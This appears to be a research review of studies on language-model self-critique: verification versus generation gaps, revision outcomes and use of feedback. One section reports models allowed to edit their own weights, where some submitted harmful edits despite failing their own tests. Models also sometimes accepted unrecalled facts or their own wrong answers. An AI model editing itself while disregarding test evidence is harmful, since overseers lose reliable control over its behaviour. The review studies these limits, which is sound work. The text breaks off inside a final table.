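Several studies in 2026 looked for the minimum size or ability that newer model families need for useful self-critique. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 models logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The models judged their own solutions and then trained to prefer the ones they had accepted. The 1B model's accuracy rose only from 7.8% to 8.4%, while the 4B model's rose from 31.0% to 40.7%. The researchers infer that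 a model needs to solve about 30% of these puzzles before its judgements are good enough to learn from.

The data only place the minimum starting accuracy somewhere between 7.8% and 31.0%, because no model started within that range. The minimum also doesn't apply to other tasks, since Qwen-2 72B improved a great deal on Sudoku from a starting accuracy below 9%. That gain came from filtering without further training, but it shows that a model can judge its answers well even when most of them are wrong.

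*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) gives a more direct counterexample to the idea that useful self-critique requires a minimum model size. Qwen3 models wrote eight answers to each question, checked them and trained on the ones that passed. Even the 0.6B model improved, by 3.2 points in mathematics, 4.4 in science and 2.1 in programming. The 8B model gained more in mathematics and programming but less in science. As in Song and colleagues' experiment, some of these gains could come from the training itself rather than from the models' skill at judging their answers.

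*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) describes another way for Qwen models to learn from their own checks. Accuracy on a single attempt improved at every model size. The chance of getting at least one correct answer in several attempts improved most in the 4B and 8B models, while the 0.6B and 1.7B models gained on two tests and declined slightly on two others.

Size was an even worse guide in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026). The paper had models check their answers by stating the probability that each was right, and tested whether this separated right answers from wrong ones. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5 7B's stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.89. The probability it had given to its chosen answer, which requires no second check, had an AUROC of only 0.56. But the slightly larger DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B did worse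 with the second check than without it. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, its stated probabilities had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance, compared with 0.67 for Qwen2.5 7B.

The comparison may be unfair to the DeepSeek model, a reasoning model, because Phalod took the judgement from the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, so the model had no chance to reason first. The wording of the question also mattered. Qwen2.5 1.5B had an AUROC of 0.55 on TruthfulQA when asked whether its answer was correct, and 0.62 when asked to audit that answer.

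### A threshold or a smooth rise

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Performance stays close to chance until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above chance. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts an objection from Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps can result from how performance is measured. An all-or-nothing score can hide a model's steady improvement until that improvement is nearly complete.

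Reporting only whether self-critique helps can also make steady improvement look like a threshold. Suppose four models of increasing size all start with 60% accuracy. The share of wrong answers they fix by revising rises from 10% to 15%, 20% and 25%, and the share of right answers they break falls from 16% to 14%, 12% and 10%. Revision therefore changes their accuracy by −5.6, −2.4, +0.8 and +4.0 points. This change improves by 3.2 points with each larger model, but if researchers report only whether revision helps, there will appear to be a threshold between the second model and the third.

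Some jumps remain even under a finer measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two multiple-choice tests of general knowledge. Scores stayed at chance until the model's loss fell below a threshold, even when measured by the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two views. In experiments that repeated training with different random starting points, each model either learned a skill or did not, but the probability of learning it could change smoothly with scale. A jump between two models may therefore be partly due to luck in training. Neither study tested self-critique.

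*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) provides the most data points on how self-critique develops. Essential AI tested 40 OLMo-2 checkpoints, ranging from 7B to 32B parameters and saved at different stages of pretraining. It selected questions that all checkpoints of a given size had answered wrongly, showed each checkpoint its own faulty reasoning followed by the word "Wait", and let it continue. The share of responses that explicitly acknowledged a mistake rose with the logarithm of training compute, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.88 across six sets of tasks. The correlations for reaching the right answer were weaker, from 0.09 to 0.69.

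These results look more like gradual growth than a sudden change, although a correlation alone cannot rule out a jump. They also cannot show whether the models would have approved correct answers, since every answer in the test was wrong. The researchers suggest that a model may be likely to develop into a reasoning model once this ability passes a critical level, but they did not test this.

Lu and colleagues found that whether larger models judge answers better depends on the measure. Among 21 models with further training, from 0.5B to 72B parameters, larger models judged answers more accurately overall and rejected fewer correct ones. However, they did not consistently accept fewer wrong answers, and in some cases accepted more.

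Even the formatting of answers can create an apparent threshold. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, asked models to review and revise their answers, mainly Qwen3.5 models from 0.8B to 9B with extended reasoning turned off. With one set of prompts, the revisions often ran out of space before stating a final answer. The scoring program marked these as wrong, so revision seemed to do harm. With improved prompts for the same models and tasks, most of the remaining unreadable answers were first attempts. Revision then seemed to help, because it gave the models a second chance to state their answers clearly.

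When Chen and colleagues then counted only cases in which the program could read both answers, the net effect of revision was close to zero in most tests of models from 4B to 12B. The 0.8B and 2B models changed their answers much more often, and frequently for the worse. They had many errors to fix but were not good enough at identifying which answers to revise. The larger models were better at this, but their revisions seldom changed anything. The researchers found only one combination of model and task in which revising just the doubtful answers looked even marginally worthwhile.

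For school mathematics, a smooth rise that crosses zero fits the evidence better than a sharp threshold. With written scores, the relative gap of the Qwen-1.5 models grows in modest steps over most of their range, and with multiple choice, even a 0.5B model provides some useful information. Sudoku is the best candidate for a real jump. Among the Qwen-2 models that Song and colleagues tested, the 7B model shows no gain and the 72B model shows a large one, but they tested no sizes in that tenfold interval, so a steep but continuous rise could produce the same results. Each size is also represented by a single training run, so the results cannot show how much was due to chance.

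### Why there is no minimum parameter count

There is no single model size at which self-critique becomes useful for every model family and task. Llama-2 7B has fourteen times as many parameters as Qwen-2 0.5B, but gains less from judging its own mathematics in six of the eight settings. Judging its own answers helps Qwen-2 7B on school mathematics but not on Sudoku or trivia.

Training compute is a better guide to useful self-critique than model size, since it also reflects how much text a model has learned from. But Song and colleagues expected the relative gap to rise at a different rate in each model family, so a result from one family does not predict the gap in another. Training a model to check its work can also change how well it critiques itself, without adding parameters. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), this training made even small models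 much more accurate at judging their own solutions.

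## Which tasks are easier to check than to do

The reason a task is hard affects how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. Davidson and colleagues sort the gaps between generating and verifying into factual, computational and aesthetic ones.

A model has a factual gap if, for example, it cannot name the capital of France but can confirm that it is Paris. Checking may be easier here because the model only has to output one word, "true" or "false". To name the capital, it has to build the name piece by piece from its whole vocabulary, and a mistake in any piece can make the answer wrong. Psychologists have long studied a similar difference between recall and recognition in people.

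A task has a computational gap when finding an answer takes a long search but checking one does not. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave models logical formulas to satisfy. One formula has 40 clauses and 19 true-or-false variables, which allow 524,288 combinations. Checking a proposed combination takes 40 short steps, one for each clause.

Aesthetic gaps arise when quality is easier to recognise than to produce. Many readers recognise great prose, but few can write it or explain what makes it great. Davidson and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models preferred stronger models' answers to their own, even though they could not write answers as good. These gaps are hard to measure because there is no correct answer to check a judgement against, so most of the evidence concerns facts and computation.

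### Why complexity theory does not settle the question

Complexity theory describes how the work of solving a problem or checking a solution grows with the problem's size. It assumes that the checker knows an efficient procedure and carries it out without mistakes. A language model may not know such a procedure, or may make mistakes when following it. This may be why the smaller Qwen-2 models that Song and colleagues tested could not usefully filter their own Sudoku solutions.

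Checking a matrix product can take much less work than computing it, but a model that doesn't think of Freivalds's algorithm, known since the 1970s, has to do the whole multiplication again. To check whether A times B equals C with this algorithm, the model multiplies B by a random column of numbers, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C times the same column. If each number in the column is chosen at random from 100 values, the check misses a wrong product at most 1% of the time. For n-by-n matrices it takes about 3n² multiplications, against n³ for the schoolbook method. That saves nothing for 3-by-3 matrices but cuts the work tenfold for 30-by-30 ones. Lu and colleagues, who included matrix multiplication among the nine tasks on which they tested verifiers, incorrectly write that there is no shortcut for checking a product.

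Checking can also help when it is not formally easier than doing the task. Checking the answer to a school word problem, for example, usually means redoing the calculation. Yet Lu and colleagues found larger verifier gains on two sets of school mathematics problems, as well as on Sudoku and logical formulas, than on questions about science, social science and common sense. They attribute the difference to the fact that checking an answer to the latter questions takes the same knowledge as giving it, as Song and colleagues argued for trivia. When models judged their own answers, however, the gains were small on every task and no larger on tasks the models found easier to solve.

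Training a model to solve problems does not necessarily teach it to check solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, models trained only to produce solutions improved little at checking them, and some became worse.

### How a factual gap opens and closes

Davidson and colleagues' experiment with invented facts shows how a factual gap develops during training. They used two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each fact appeared in ten differently worded statements, and the models saw no questions about the facts until the test. To counter any tendency to agree, they asked the models both whether a proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

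All eight models learned to verify facts before they could produce them. The gap between the two abilities closed faster in the larger models and never closed in the 3.8B Phi-4 model. The training loss could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so a developer who watches only the loss can't tell which facts a model can recognise but not produce.

The test may have made verification look easier than it is. The paper's examples of false statements pair an invented name with a real one, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. A model can reject this pairing using information it already has about malaria. It might also accept a true statement merely because it has encountered the two invented names together. Success on such examples doesn't show that a model could tell which of two invented drugs cures an invented disease.

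The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from a Wikipedia-based dataset. The models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher point. Larger models and models that had trained longer on the invented facts kept more of their ability to verify them.

In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues changed the answer in every training statement and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Nothing in their training indicated that the old answer was now wrong. A model in this state would not catch an outdated answer by checking whether the answer is true.

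### Tests on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

These experiments suggest three regimes: too little data for either ability, a gap in which the model can only verify the fact, and convergence.

Davidson and colleagues looked for the same regimes in OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models. They could not control what these models had learned, so they chose facts from 2002 to 2024 that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores, and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers. They asked each model for the fact, then asked it to judge the true value and an altered one, such as a basketball score with up to ten points added or subtracted.

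The models passed through the three regimes in the expected order. They did worst on older and less widely covered events. They converged earliest for the share index and never fully converged for lottery numbers, even in recent years. Other differences between the kinds of facts could have contributed to this pattern, but the altered values were at least much harder to dismiss than an invented cure for malaria.

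The table gives averages over the three kinds of facts, with the models set to low reasoning effort.

| Model | Facts produced (%) | True statements accepted, T (%) | False statements accepted, F (%) | T − F (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.4 | 45 | 82 | 36 | 46 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 46 | 25 |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 71 | −22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 17 | 65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 25 | 64 |
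| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 44 | 34 |

Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but their raw measure can show a wide gap even when a model checks poorly. It subtracts the share of facts a model produced from the accuracy of its verdicts. GPT 5.4 nano has the widest gap, at 39 points, yet only 39% of its verdicts were right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. It accepted false statements more often than true ones. The trend reverses under T − F, the share of true statements accepted minus the share of false statements accepted. By that measure, the smallest model in each family is the worst at telling true statements from false ones.

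For the larger models, verification could be useful even when their answers were unreliable. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for only about half of the NBA games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of true scores and only 12% of altered ones. Davidson and colleagues imagine that Alice and Bob disagree about one of these scores, and Alice is right. If GPT 5.4 judges each claim independently, it accepts Alice's score and rejects Bob's 70% of the time, and it accepts Bob's and rejects Alice's 2.4% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

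Models sometimes judged whether a statement was true without recalling the fact. In one response about a 2002 lottery draw, the model wrote that it could not look up the numbers, but accepted them because statements in such prompts are often accurate. Several models declined to produce facts they were unlikely to know, but none declined to give a verdict.

The researchers also found signs that models confuse old and new answers. They asked models whether a song had held a certain rank in a given week on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. Models were less likely to reject a wrong song if it had held that rank in a nearby week than if the researchers had picked it at random from the top ten.

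### Recognising an answer the model did not produce

These results seem to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that base models gained almost nothing from filtering their own answers to trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that those models had seen the facts often enough to close the gap between answering and checking. This can't be the whole explanation, because even the largest Qwen-2 model got most of the questions wrong. Many of the other facts may have been too obscure for the models to verify at all.

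The source of the proposed answers matters too. Davidson and colleagues supplied a true answer and a false one, as a user might, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers. When a model judges its own answers, being able to recognize the right one helps little if the model almost never produces it. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, there is only a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight is right, so even a perfect verifier could not find a correct answer more often than that.

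*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy improves when the correct answer is supplied as a candidate. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and trained a simple classifier to judge answers from the model's internal activity. On average, the models' ordinary answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the sample the classifier scored highest raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever the model had failed to produce it, accuracy with the same classifier rose to 32.0%. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

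The classifier learned from answers that the researchers had labelled, so it shows what information a model contains, but the model's own verdicts may use less of that information. Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The model gave a probability of 76% to the answer "BMW", a company that makes an engine called the B58. In 1,000 attempts it never wrote "Volvo Buses", the correct answer in the dataset. When asked whether "Volvo Buses" was correct, it put the probability at 98%, but it also gave 98% to "BMW Group" and 94% to "BMW", so it would have accepted its own wrong answer.

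Multiple-choice questions also supply the correct answer. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the preceding text of the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when they answered ordinary questions without reasoning first, they failed to reliably recall 26–34% of the facts.

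Nearly all the models had more trouble when a question reversed the order of the source text. For example, the band Oasis might appear in the text before the club where it first played, but the models would be given the club and asked for the band. When the models could choose from a list of answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones, so they had evidently learned the connection but needed to see the answer to use that connection in reverse.

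Reasoning can sometimes help a model recall a missing answer. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly. Davidson and colleagues saw almost no change in the share of facts produced when they increased reasoning effort, but they compared low effort with medium, while Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning. Reasoning may also be better at retrieving a band's name, which has many associations, than the closing value of a share index on a particular day.

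More reasoning can also make a model more likely to accept both true and false statements. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium, its acceptance rate rose from 71% to 91% for true statements and from 46% to 57% for false ones.

### Revising answers on different kinds of task

Stav and colleagues asked five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. Besides logical formulas, they used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of 23 difficult tasks; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions; and three word games. In Wordle, the player guesses a hidden five-letter word, and in Hangman, the player guesses a word letter by letter. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue to lead its partner to three of the six words on the board.

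The table shows the scores before and after revision. The "Gemini Pro" column combines two models because Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro Preview during the study. The scores for Humanity's Last Exam, Wordle and Hangman come from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Task | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical formulas (%) | 34.6 → 65.0 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 60.7 → 82.9 | 97.0 → 100 |
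| BBEH, short answers (%) | 17.0 → 25.7 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 80.9 → 82.3 |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | 13.5 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 23.5 | 34.2 → 35.4 |
| Wordle (0 to 100) | 1.8 → 0.3 | 30.7 → 36.5 | 3.9 → 6.0 | 8.8 → 27.5 | 42.3 → 43.7 |
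| Hangman (0 to 100) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 51.7 | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.20 → 1.29 | 1.89 → 2.07 |

Revision produced the clearest gains on the logical formulas, where it fixed between 50% and 100% of each model's wrong answers and broke at most 6% of its right ones. The revision prompt included instructions for checking, one clause at a time, whether each was satisfied, so the models did not have to work out a checking procedure themselves.

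Revision looks much less impressive on Humanity's Last Exam, even though every model's score rose. It fixed only 10–19% of wrong answers and broke 27–77% of right ones. Scores rose because the models started with so few right answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 first answered 22 of the 200 questions correctly, then lost 17 of those answers and gained 22 others. This looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

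On BBEH, revision corrected 9–27% of wrong answers and made 0.5–38% of right answers wrong. These results are harder to interpret because the first prompt asked only for a short answer or a letter, while the revision prompt allowed the models to think step by step. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reasoning that the models could have done the first time.

### Do easily checked tasks gain more?

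Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate each BBEH task from 1 to 100 on how easy its answers are to verify and on how much reasoning it takes. They compared these ratings with the change in accuracy after revision, averaged over the five models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning.

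Only the revision prompt invited step-by-step thinking, so one would expect the tasks that need the most reasoning to gain the most, even if the models never found an error. The correlation between gains and ease of verification is harder to explain this way, because the ratings for reasoning and ease of verification were only weakly correlated (0.19). The gains were also nearly uncorrelated with a task's starting accuracy (0.05).

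Ease of verification is still only a rough guide. Movie recommendation, with a low rating of 8, lost 4.3 percentage points. But zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out who has what from a list of clues, gained the most, 16.2 points, with a rating of only 36. Dyck languages, a bracket-matching task, had the highest rating, 83, but gained only 3.1 points. These figures are averages, and the correlation between rating and gain varied by model. It was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, and it was statistically significant for three of the five models.

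### The threshold depends on both the model and the task

Stav and colleagues found weak results for both the least and most capable models. They suggest that Gemini Pro gained little because its first answers left little room for improvement, or because it had already corrected itself while reasoning. Lack of room can't explain its gain of only 1.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. It seems that it couldn't recognise or repair most of those errors.

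Mistral Large almost never won at Wordle, and revision did not help. It changed hardly any of its guesses when asked to reconsider them, so the small drop in its score probably reflects variation between games.

A low starting score did not always prevent improvement. Mistral Large was also the weakest model on the logical formulas, but it gained 30 points there, more than any other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 did not change any correct answers to wrong ones on the formulas, but in Codenames, where a clue is seldom simply right or wrong, it replaced 99% of its clues and did worse.

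The point at which self-critique becomes useful depends on both the model and the task. A developer who has seen a model correct its own answers to logic puzzles still has to test it on expert questions before relying on its self-critique there. The test should use the model's own mistakes, because a model may accept its own wrong answers even if it rejects those from other sources.

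## From noticing an error to correcting it

A model that recognises a wrong answer may still be unable to improve it. To revise successfully, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the error, produce a better answer, and leave right answers alone. It can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, a model that never changes its answers leaves all the right ones alone but doesn't correct any errors.

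*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a reasoning mistake that is no reason to change the answer. Google's PaLM 2 had to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. Its fourth step left out "hypochlorite", but its final answer listed all four words correctly. A critic could find this mistake, conclude that the answer was wrong, and replace it with an incorrect one. Such cases can be common. Among PaLM 2's solutions to a set of logical deduction problems, at least 39 of the 45 correct answers came with a mistake in the reasoning.

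### How the early gains disappeared

The 2023 papers that introduced Self-Refine, Reflexion and RCI reported large gains from having models criticise and revise their own answers. Huang and colleagues traced many of these gains to the design of the experiments. In the Reflexion and RCI experiments, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop revision.

On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, this procedure raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 89.7%. Random guessing would have done almost as well, because each question has only five options. A model that used two more attempts to guess among the options it hadn't tried would have reached 87.9%. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, one round of revision cut its accuracy to 38.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the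 model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards one of those options.

GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 95.5% to 91.5% on the GSM8K word problems after one round of self-correction. The size of the drop also depended on the wording of the request. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when asked to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when asked to verify its answer and explain. None of the wordings tested raised accuracy above that of the first answers.

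Self-Refine had a different flaw. It reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a task that required text containing certain words, but its feedback prompt described the task more fully than its initial prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the initial prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues found unrealistic and unfair experiments throughout the literature on self-correction. They call an experiment unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the correct answers, and unfair if it handicaps the first attempt, for example by allowing a search engine only during revision. Setting these studies aside, they found no major work in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks.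 The exceptions were tasks that are unusually easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where a model can check each name separately.

### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback, since researchers widely agreed that models could revise well once they had it. Tyen and colleagues, who had provided some of the evidence, collected 2,186 chains of reasoning that PaLM 2 had written on five tasks and asked five models to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 53% of the time. PaLM 2 was right about its own reasoning 17–25% of the time, depending on the method. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were in the four tasks they labelled.

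Asking about each step separately helped the models find mistakes, but it also made them worse at recognising when there were none. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra question gives the model another chance to report a mistake.

They then tested correction separately. They told PaLM 2 where its first mistake was, had it rewrite that step until it produced something different, and let it continue from there. For comparison, they had it rewrite a randomly chosen step.

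Models have since become much better at finding mistakes. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) repeated the mistake-finding test with reasoning models, and OpenAI's o3 did far better than GPT-4 on every task. The table combines the two studies, and its last three columns show what happened when PaLM 2 rewrote a step.

| Task | GPT-4 finds first mistake (%) | o3 finds first mistake (%) | Wrong answers fixed, true location (%) | Wrong answers fixed, random location (%) | Right answers broken, true location (%) |
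| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 35.0 | 64.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3 | 92.0 | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Dyck languages | 17.1 | 88.7 | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 |

Giving PaLM 2 the true location of its mistake roughly doubled the number of answers it corrected on most tasks, so finding the mistake was a real obstacle. But even then, it corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers on every task, so the claim that models can correct errors when given their location is too strong.

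The experiment also made it easy to leave right answers alone, because PaLM 2 rewrote only reasoning that contained a mistake. It could therefore spoil a right answer only if it had reached that answer through faulty reasoning. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects task, a model that corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rates as PaLM 2 would improve if its accuracy started at 50%, rising to 68.6%, but would fall from 99% to 92.8%. The fall depends on such an accurate model reaching right answers through faulty reasoning as often as PaLM 2 did, which seems unlikely.

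The results for o3 show that it can find PaLM 2's mistakes, which may be easier for it to see than its own. Von Recum and colleagues also interrupted other reasoning models partway through their solutions and inserted false facts or wrong steps. The models usually recovered, and larger ones did so more reliably. However, the models hadn't made these mistakes themselves, and the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved.

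### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

*Confidence v.s. Critique* measures the last two abilities by the share of right answers that a model keeps and the share of wrong answers that it fixes. To compare models with different starting accuracy, p, it uses a score that can be written as

relative self-correction score = ½ + (change in accuracy) / (2p(1 − p)).

The formula places the final accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 corresponds to p², the chance that two independent attempts are both right, and 1 to 2p − p², the chance that at least one is. A score of 0.5 means accuracy did not change. On GSM8K, Llama 3 8B improved from 71.0% to 78.1% and scored 0.67. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1% and scored 0.37.

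The eleven models were much better at keeping right answers than at fixing wrong ones. On GSM8K, each model kept at least 87% of its right answers but fixed between 4% and 48% of its wrong ones.

The researchers then tried to improve Llama 3 8B's revisions by changing the prompt. Prompts that encouraged confidence preserved right answers but left more wrong ones in place, while prompts that encouraged criticism had the opposite effect. The results are easiest to interpret on the BoolQ yes-or-no questions, because switching an answer always makes a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Llama 3 8B's initial accuracy was 62.3%, and the final accuracy in the last two rows can be calculated from this figure and the two switching rates.

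| Prompt | Right answers switched (%) | Wrong answers switched (%) | Final accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asks the question again | 14.0 | 29.8 | 64.8 |
| Encourages confidence | 3.9 | 8.9 | 63.2 |
| Encourages criticism | 45.4 | 62.3 | 57.5 |

With all three prompts, the model switched wrong answers more often than right ones, so it had some ability to detect its errors. The prompts mainly changed how readily it switched, much as moving a verifier's threshold changes T and F together.

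Training can produce the same effect in an extreme form. Llama-2 7B, when trained only on examples of wrong answers being corrected, learned to reverse almost every BoolQ answer. It fixed 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones. When it was trained on a mixture of corrected and kept answers instead, revision raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) uses the same two rates to predict how well revision will work on new tasks, and reports that Liu and Meng defined them independently in the same year.

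### Whether models use correct feedback

If producing feedback were the only obstacle, models given correct feedback should fix nearly all their errors. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, if there was one, the full solution. A filter hid the final answer, and the model being tested tried again, up to ten attempts in total. The process stopped at the first right answer, so the model didn't have to detect errors or leave right answers alone.

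Detailed feedback helped a great deal. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, 26.7 points higher than when it learned only that its answers were wrong. But every model's accuracy levelled off below what the researchers calculated it would reach if the model used all the sound feedback. On some multiple-choice questions, models kept returning to the same one or two answers, even though they had enough attempts to try every option.

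The researchers had another model classify the errors that remained after two versions of Claude 3.7 had made ten attempts. On the four sets of questions they report, the classifying model attributed 63–100% of these errors to a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. The researchers call this resistance, which may be misleading because a model might accept a correction to one step and then make a new mistake in the next, and the classification doesn't separate this from ignoring the feedback. On an unfamiliar form of multiplication, no model scored above 20%, which looks at least partly like a lack of skill.

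It remains unclear why some errors persisted. Neither the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject nor the number of reasoning steps explained which errors persisted, and different models got stuck on different questions. Discarding answers that a model had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, used simpler tasks, in which a program can list every remaining error. In one, a model had to write a text of an exact length that included certain phrases. After each draft, the program reported any missing phrases and how many words to add or remove. The other tasks set rules about which words to use or avoid and about the number or length of sentences. Nineteen models could each revise a text up to eight times.

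When feedback specified exactly what to change, average success in using it ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. The strongest models can therefore use such feedback almost perfectly. Among the others, size predicted success poorly. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 75.8% of the time, while Qwen3 32B succeeded only 56.0% of the time.

The quality of the first drafts does not fully explain these differences. When given the same drafts to revise to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 42 to 77 percentage points more often than three other models with 9 to 14 billion parameters.

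Many of the weaker models got stuck repeating earlier drafts. In 85% of the failed attempts to write to an exact length, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Deleting the earlier conversation, while keeping the current draft and feedback, made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to escape the repetition at the next step. But it raised eventual success by only 11 points, to 22%, because the new drafts were often still wrong.

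### Acting on one's own test results

A model can also gather evidence about its work by running tests, but it must then act on the results. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in four Qwen3.5 models. Each model received graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could use code to edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. It could test the edited version against the original on the same problems before deciding whether to submit the edit. The researchers blocked ordinary training methods.

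The 2B model never ran a test. The 4B model ran 17 tests, and its edited versions solved no problems in any of them, but it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model ran 18 tests, all on problems it already got wrong, so they could not show a loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to zero.

The 27B model withdrew a failing edit in its first session. In its second, it dropped several edits that its tests showed were harmful and submitted one that tested well, which raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In eight later sessions, the software also tested each final edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model withdrew its edit in five of these sessions and submitted it in three, and the best of the submitted edits improved its accuracy by 6.6 points.

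Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-improve in this way emerges with scale. The 4B model's behaviour does show that a model can have clear evidence of failure without acting on it. But the comparison between sizes is uneven, because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. Most of the 27B model's sessions also used a shorter limit on answer length, which reduced the compute each test needed. In its one session at the limit used for all the models, the 27B model did not improve itself either, though it rightly withdrew its edit. The test results also depended on the correct answers to the practice problems, so this is evidence about using external feedback rather than about self-critique alone.

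### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which the most accurate of three older models fixed the smallest share of its errors. Each model answered 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, and Li tested error detection and correction only on the wrong answers.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
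| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers at first | 470 | 332 | 352 |
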